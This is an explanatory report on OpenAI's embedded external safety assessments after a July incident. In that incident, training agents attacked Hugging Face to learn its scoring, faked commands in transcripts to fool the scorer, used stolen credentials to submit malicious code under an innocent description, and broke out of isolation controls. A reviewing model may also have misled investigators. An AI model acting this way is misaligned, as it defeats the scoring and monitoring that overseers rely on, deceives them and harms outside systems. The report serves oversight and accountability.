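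About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task, but over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours still joined in. Some agents also risked failing their own task to take part in experiments whose results would help the others cheat.

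At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained faked commands, meaning the transcript showed an agent running one command when it had run another. All the fakes METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

In every case METR saw, the agents wrote in their chains of thought that they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. Someone who saw only their actions might have concluded that they were hiding from OpenAI's staff. The agents also showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train on them. An investigator with the same access to a less readable model would have learned less, so the researchers' requests about auditors and monitorability support each other.

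### What OpenAI kept out of scope

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. According to METR, the agreed period began on 26 June, but virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. Either way, the investigation left out the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

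METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The two sides excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

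That largely answers Senator Blumenthal's question about whether OpenAI had restricted the investigation. OpenAI had restricted it, and METR had accepted the restrictions and published them. The resulting account covers what the agents did in detail but includes little about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, although METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

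The investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent under review had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled it.

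METR also disclosed that, while negotiating redactions and editing the text, its staff knew a bad experience might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future. METR said this affected some of its judgement calls, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on invitations always has some reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

### Altman's pledge and the September principles

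On 12 September, Altman made a pledge similar to Anthropic's earlier one to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. The ordinary meaning of "employee-like" is fairly clear, though the term has no technical definition. A safety researcher at OpenAI can search internal documents, follow discussions between colleagues and ask people on other teams questions without getting permission each time. No employee sees everything, so an evaluator with employee-like access might still be unable to read legal advice or personnel files.

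On 22 September, OpenAI added that it would let outside groups assess its models during training, not only before launch, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026). It did not yet name a partner or set terms of access.

A second document, by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, set out four areas for assessment and seven principles. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that OpenAI wants much of the work to centre on safety claims. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested with evidence, and it should come with its conditions and assumptions. Several claims together make up a safety case, the kind of argument Wang had worked on at OpenAI.

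For example, OpenAI might claim that its monitor will flag any agent that tries to leave its test environment. An assessor could plant escape attempts and count how many the monitor catches. The assessor could also check the assumptions behind the claim, such as whether the monitor receives every agent's traffic, and whether staff keep to the conditions. OpenAI's document also covers whether training rewards deception or getting round restrictions.

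The other work described includes attempts to defeat OpenAI's safeguards with "grey box" access, meaning the assessor knows something about how the system works inside. OpenAI also wants authorised tests of how agents behave around access controls under realistic conditions. A company would get time to fix problems before an assessor published its findings, and could ask for redactions.

This is a sensible plan for checking OpenAI's arguments, but an assessor who checks only written claims may miss a danger that nobody thought to include. OpenAI seemed to accept this, because it wrote that access should help assessors "identify risks we may have missed". To do that, assessors need some freedom to investigate beyond the written claims.

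A week later, Apollo Research, one of the future assessors, argued for that freedom in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo pointed out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do serious harm inside a company before its release, and some risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo concluded that meaningful outside testing requires "employee-equivalent access".

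### The November agreements

OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors on 16 November. On the same day, Altman said at a conference that an outside opinion on safety work was "going to be increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The table combines OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quoted it, with the assessors' own descriptions and NPR's report.

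| Assessor | Question | Staff and duration | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developers, and would safeguards notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training and test records, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two public reports, after redaction |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety-case documents | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
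| METR | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any its tests missed? | METR staff, in the first of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, monitoring records for that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about problems in training? | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

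A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. An assessor can compare several checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating. Interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model, may become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative.

The agreements involve considerably more work than the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which took three people a total of 18 working days. If all six Apollo evaluators worked full time for four months, they would put in about 500. Apollo's questions are also close to the concerns in the letter. It wants to know whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether hard tests or internal use bring out this behaviour, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it.

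METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. It also plans to assess how well OpenAI's monitoring systems work.

Goodfire's role is different because its findings are primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though still useful. He cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. Goodfire's refusal suggests some independence, but the public will learn less about OpenAI's safety from its work than from a report written for outsiders.

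OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord it had signed in September. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The programme may well meet the accord, which makes the omission look more like a retreat from the pledge.

### How the rules work

OpenAI set out protocols for all four assessments, covering scope, working environment, conversations with staff, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in the most detail.

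OpenAI and the assessor first agree on the question and the material needed to answer it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce staff can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Refusing therefore has some downside for OpenAI, although readers may struggle to judge how important the missing material was.

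Each member of Transluce's team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team will work on site, on devices OpenAI provides. These are ordinary precautions for people who will handle unreleased models. They would be a problem if OpenAI used them to exclude a critic who posed no security risk.

Once inside OpenAI, Apollo's evaluators can talk freely to employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reported.

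In posts that Mowshowitz quoted, Apollo said that it can publish what an approved employee tells it only if it has independent evidence or OpenAI confirms the information in a formal attestation. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the redactions affect its findings. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limitations of Apollo's work as an essential part of the pilot.

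Transluce keeps editorial control on similar terms but accepts a stricter limit, which bars it from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal research model was the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a great deal about it in August. Transluce's terms would have kept those results from the public.

Transluce will, however, give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, one of the bodies that the fired researchers addressed. Transluce can take a dispute to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, or raise a concern with the committee directly. This is one of the better features of the agreement, because executives cannot stop the committee from seeing findings that are withheld from the public.

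Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Balesni, for example, helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols. In other industries, a cooling-off period is usually a required wait before someone moves between a company and its auditor, so that auditors aren't tempted to go easy on a future employer. Transluce refuses payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and workspace.

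### How one remark could reach the public

Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that the monitoring system did not cover one group of internal agents for two weeks in October. This would matter because Apollo wants to know whether models have tried to undermine controls during internal use, and a lack of alarms about those agents in those two weeks would not be evidence that they hadn't.

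Under the terms that Apollo and OpenAI have described, the remark would have to go through roughly these steps:

1. The evaluator checks whether the engineer is an approved contact. If not, and the engineer made the approach, the evaluator has to involve OpenAI before they discuss the gap in any detail.
2. Apollo looks for evidence of its own, such as two weeks of missing entries in the monitoring records. If those records fall outside the agreed access, it needs OpenAI's permission to see them.
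3. If Apollo cannot establish the gap independently, it asks OpenAI to attest to it.
4. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain which conclusion it could not reach. It cannot publish what the engineer said.
5. If OpenAI attests, or Apollo finds good evidence, the gap can go into the draft. OpenAI may then ask Apollo to remove confidential details, such as what the agents were working on.
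6. OpenAI may get time to fix the fault before Apollo publishes the finding.

Some of this is reasonable. Checking a remark before publishing it protects readers as well as OpenAI, because the engineer could be mistaken or might not know that a different monitor was covering those agents. METR's investigators misunderstood a term in the agents' messages until their third visit, when they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

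The process is weak because OpenAI controls both routes to publication. It decides which records Apollo can see and whether to attest. Readers of a public note that OpenAI "declined to attest to a statement about monitoring" would not learn whether the gap was an hour or a year. The engineer also takes a risk, because if only a few approved employees know about the monitoring system, a request for attestation could make it fairly easy to guess who had talked. After the October firings, the engineer may prefer to say nothing.

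The August investigation worked a little differently. METR published some things it had learned in conversation, for example that several researchers had said the models had tended to build unauthorised message boards since at least May. OpenAI had the final say then too, since it could have struck that out, but the sentence stayed in as long as OpenAI did not object. Under Apollo's terms, such a sentence stays out unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it, so a cautious legal department could block unproven claims by not confirming them.

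### How far this is from employee-like access

Transluce wrote that, for its own pilot, OpenAI had agreed to more access than outside evaluators generally get, but that this access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

Apollo's evaluators will spend four months at OpenAI, and in that respect they will be closer to employees than Transluce's. They still cannot speak freely to whoever knows the answer to a question. An employee who hears about a strange result in another team can ask about it, and may learn something nobody had planned to look for. For an evaluator, the freedom to ask is probably the most valuable part of being inside, because documents tend to cover problems the company already knows about.

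GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, set out a useful independent standard in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September. It defined employee-like access as covering a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommended that companies begin the assessments at once and make them continuous, and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months and have clear ways to escalate concerns.

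OpenAI began quickly, within two months of that paper, but the assessments by Apollo and Transluce are not continuous. Transluce's six weeks run from early December to mid-January, so its team would miss a problem that began in February. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would narrow the gap, but they have not settled the details.

Apollo's two reports in four months would meet GovAI's standard for frequency if they came out on time, but only while the pilot lasts. Transluce's route to the Safety and Security Committee comes close to what GovAI wanted for escalation.

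GovAI also said assessments should cover at least three subjects: the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and the models' alignment. The November programme covers alignment well and monitoring to some extent, but none of the four assessors focuses mainly on security controls. That is a notable gap because the July attack began when agents found a way round the controls that were supposed to isolate them.

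### Critics' objections and OpenAI's replies

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. "They tell you what you're missing," she said of employees. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Slack would be useful to an assessor because people often write there before they know what they think. Someone might mention that a test result looks too good, and colleagues might discuss whether to rerun the test. If they did, the final safety document might contain only the second result, and an assessor who never saw the exchange would have no reason to ask about the first.

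There are reasonable objections to opening all of Slack to outsiders. Staff discuss illness, pay and legal disputes there, and might write less frankly if they knew outsiders were reading. But OpenAI could open only the channels where staff discuss training and monitoring, or let an assessor search for particular terms. Either would be closer to Altman's pledge than no access.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to "deepen these relationships over time". OpenAI also told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list, and that they had a process for getting statements from the company about things they had learned informally. Ahmad, who had written the September principles, posted that OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and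 models its researchers use.

The point about standards is only partly right, because although no standard binds OpenAI, GovAI had published recommendations two months earlier. Transluce also plans to document its working conditions with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The critics were mostly holding OpenAI to a standard that its chief executive had set.

The promise of deeper access is more persuasive, because OpenAI has kept a similar one before. In August, when METR found the data incomplete, OpenAI gave it six days instead of two and more than four times as many transcripts. A company that had never hosted a long assessment might sensibly start with a small one. But Altman did not describe his September pledge as a distant goal, and OpenAI has not published a date for giving assessors employee-like access.

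OpenAI's reply about contacts answers part of Von Arx's objection. An assessor who knows whom to ask for can request a meeting, and would have grounds for a public complaint if OpenAI refused too often. This does not help an assessor who does not know which employees have relevant information. OpenAI's replies to NPR did not address the lack of access to Slack.

In their letter, Korbak and the other fired researchers had warned that fear among staff and unclear rules would "weaken third-party accountability". After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had employee-level access, rather than being hired for a specific job. NPR reported that he called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

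Korbak had been fired and was in dispute with OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge of its motives, but he was right about the terms of access. The four assessors do have specific jobs, and Transluce, which had good reason to keep a good relationship with OpenAI, agreed that its access was not employee-like. It is less clear that OpenAI was trying to retreat quietly, because it let the assessors publish the restrictions on their access, which made the shortfall easy to see.

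### Apollo's complaint in December

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo publicly complained that OpenAI was not providing even the access it had described. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms, which it accepted in November, did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 4 December 2026).

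Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety.

The November texts mostly support Apollo's account of what it had reason to expect. Apollo Research had announced that it would assess models "throughout training, evaluations, and internal deployment", though with "scoped rules of access". Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI meant to start small and add more later, and the assessment does have two stages. But in the passage Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI had promised that the first stage would include access to "selected public and unreleased models", monitoring systems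 and flagged behaviour. If Meinke described OpenAI's position accurately, the company had narrowed its offer to one part of one model's training.

Chen disputes that description, and neither side has published the agreement or their messages about it. Both may be partly right. OpenAI could have proposed part of one training run as a starting point, and Apollo could have thought that was all it would get.

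The difference would determine what Apollo can find out. With data from one part of one model's training, it could look for rewards that encouraged the model to undermine its controls at that stage. It could not tell whether other training had done the same, or whether models had tried to undermine their controls while working inside OpenAI. In a memo that Faisal quoted, Nightingale called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". A report based on this access could find no problem and still leave most of Apollo's questions unanswered.

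The complaint shows one part of the November terms working. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its limits, and the public learned about the dispute in the first weeks of the pilot rather than months later in a footnote. Chen's annoyed reply illustrates the pressure METR described in August, since an assessor who complains publicly has to keep asking the same company for access. Apollo and OpenAI were still in talks as of 5 December, so OpenAI could still provide what it announced.
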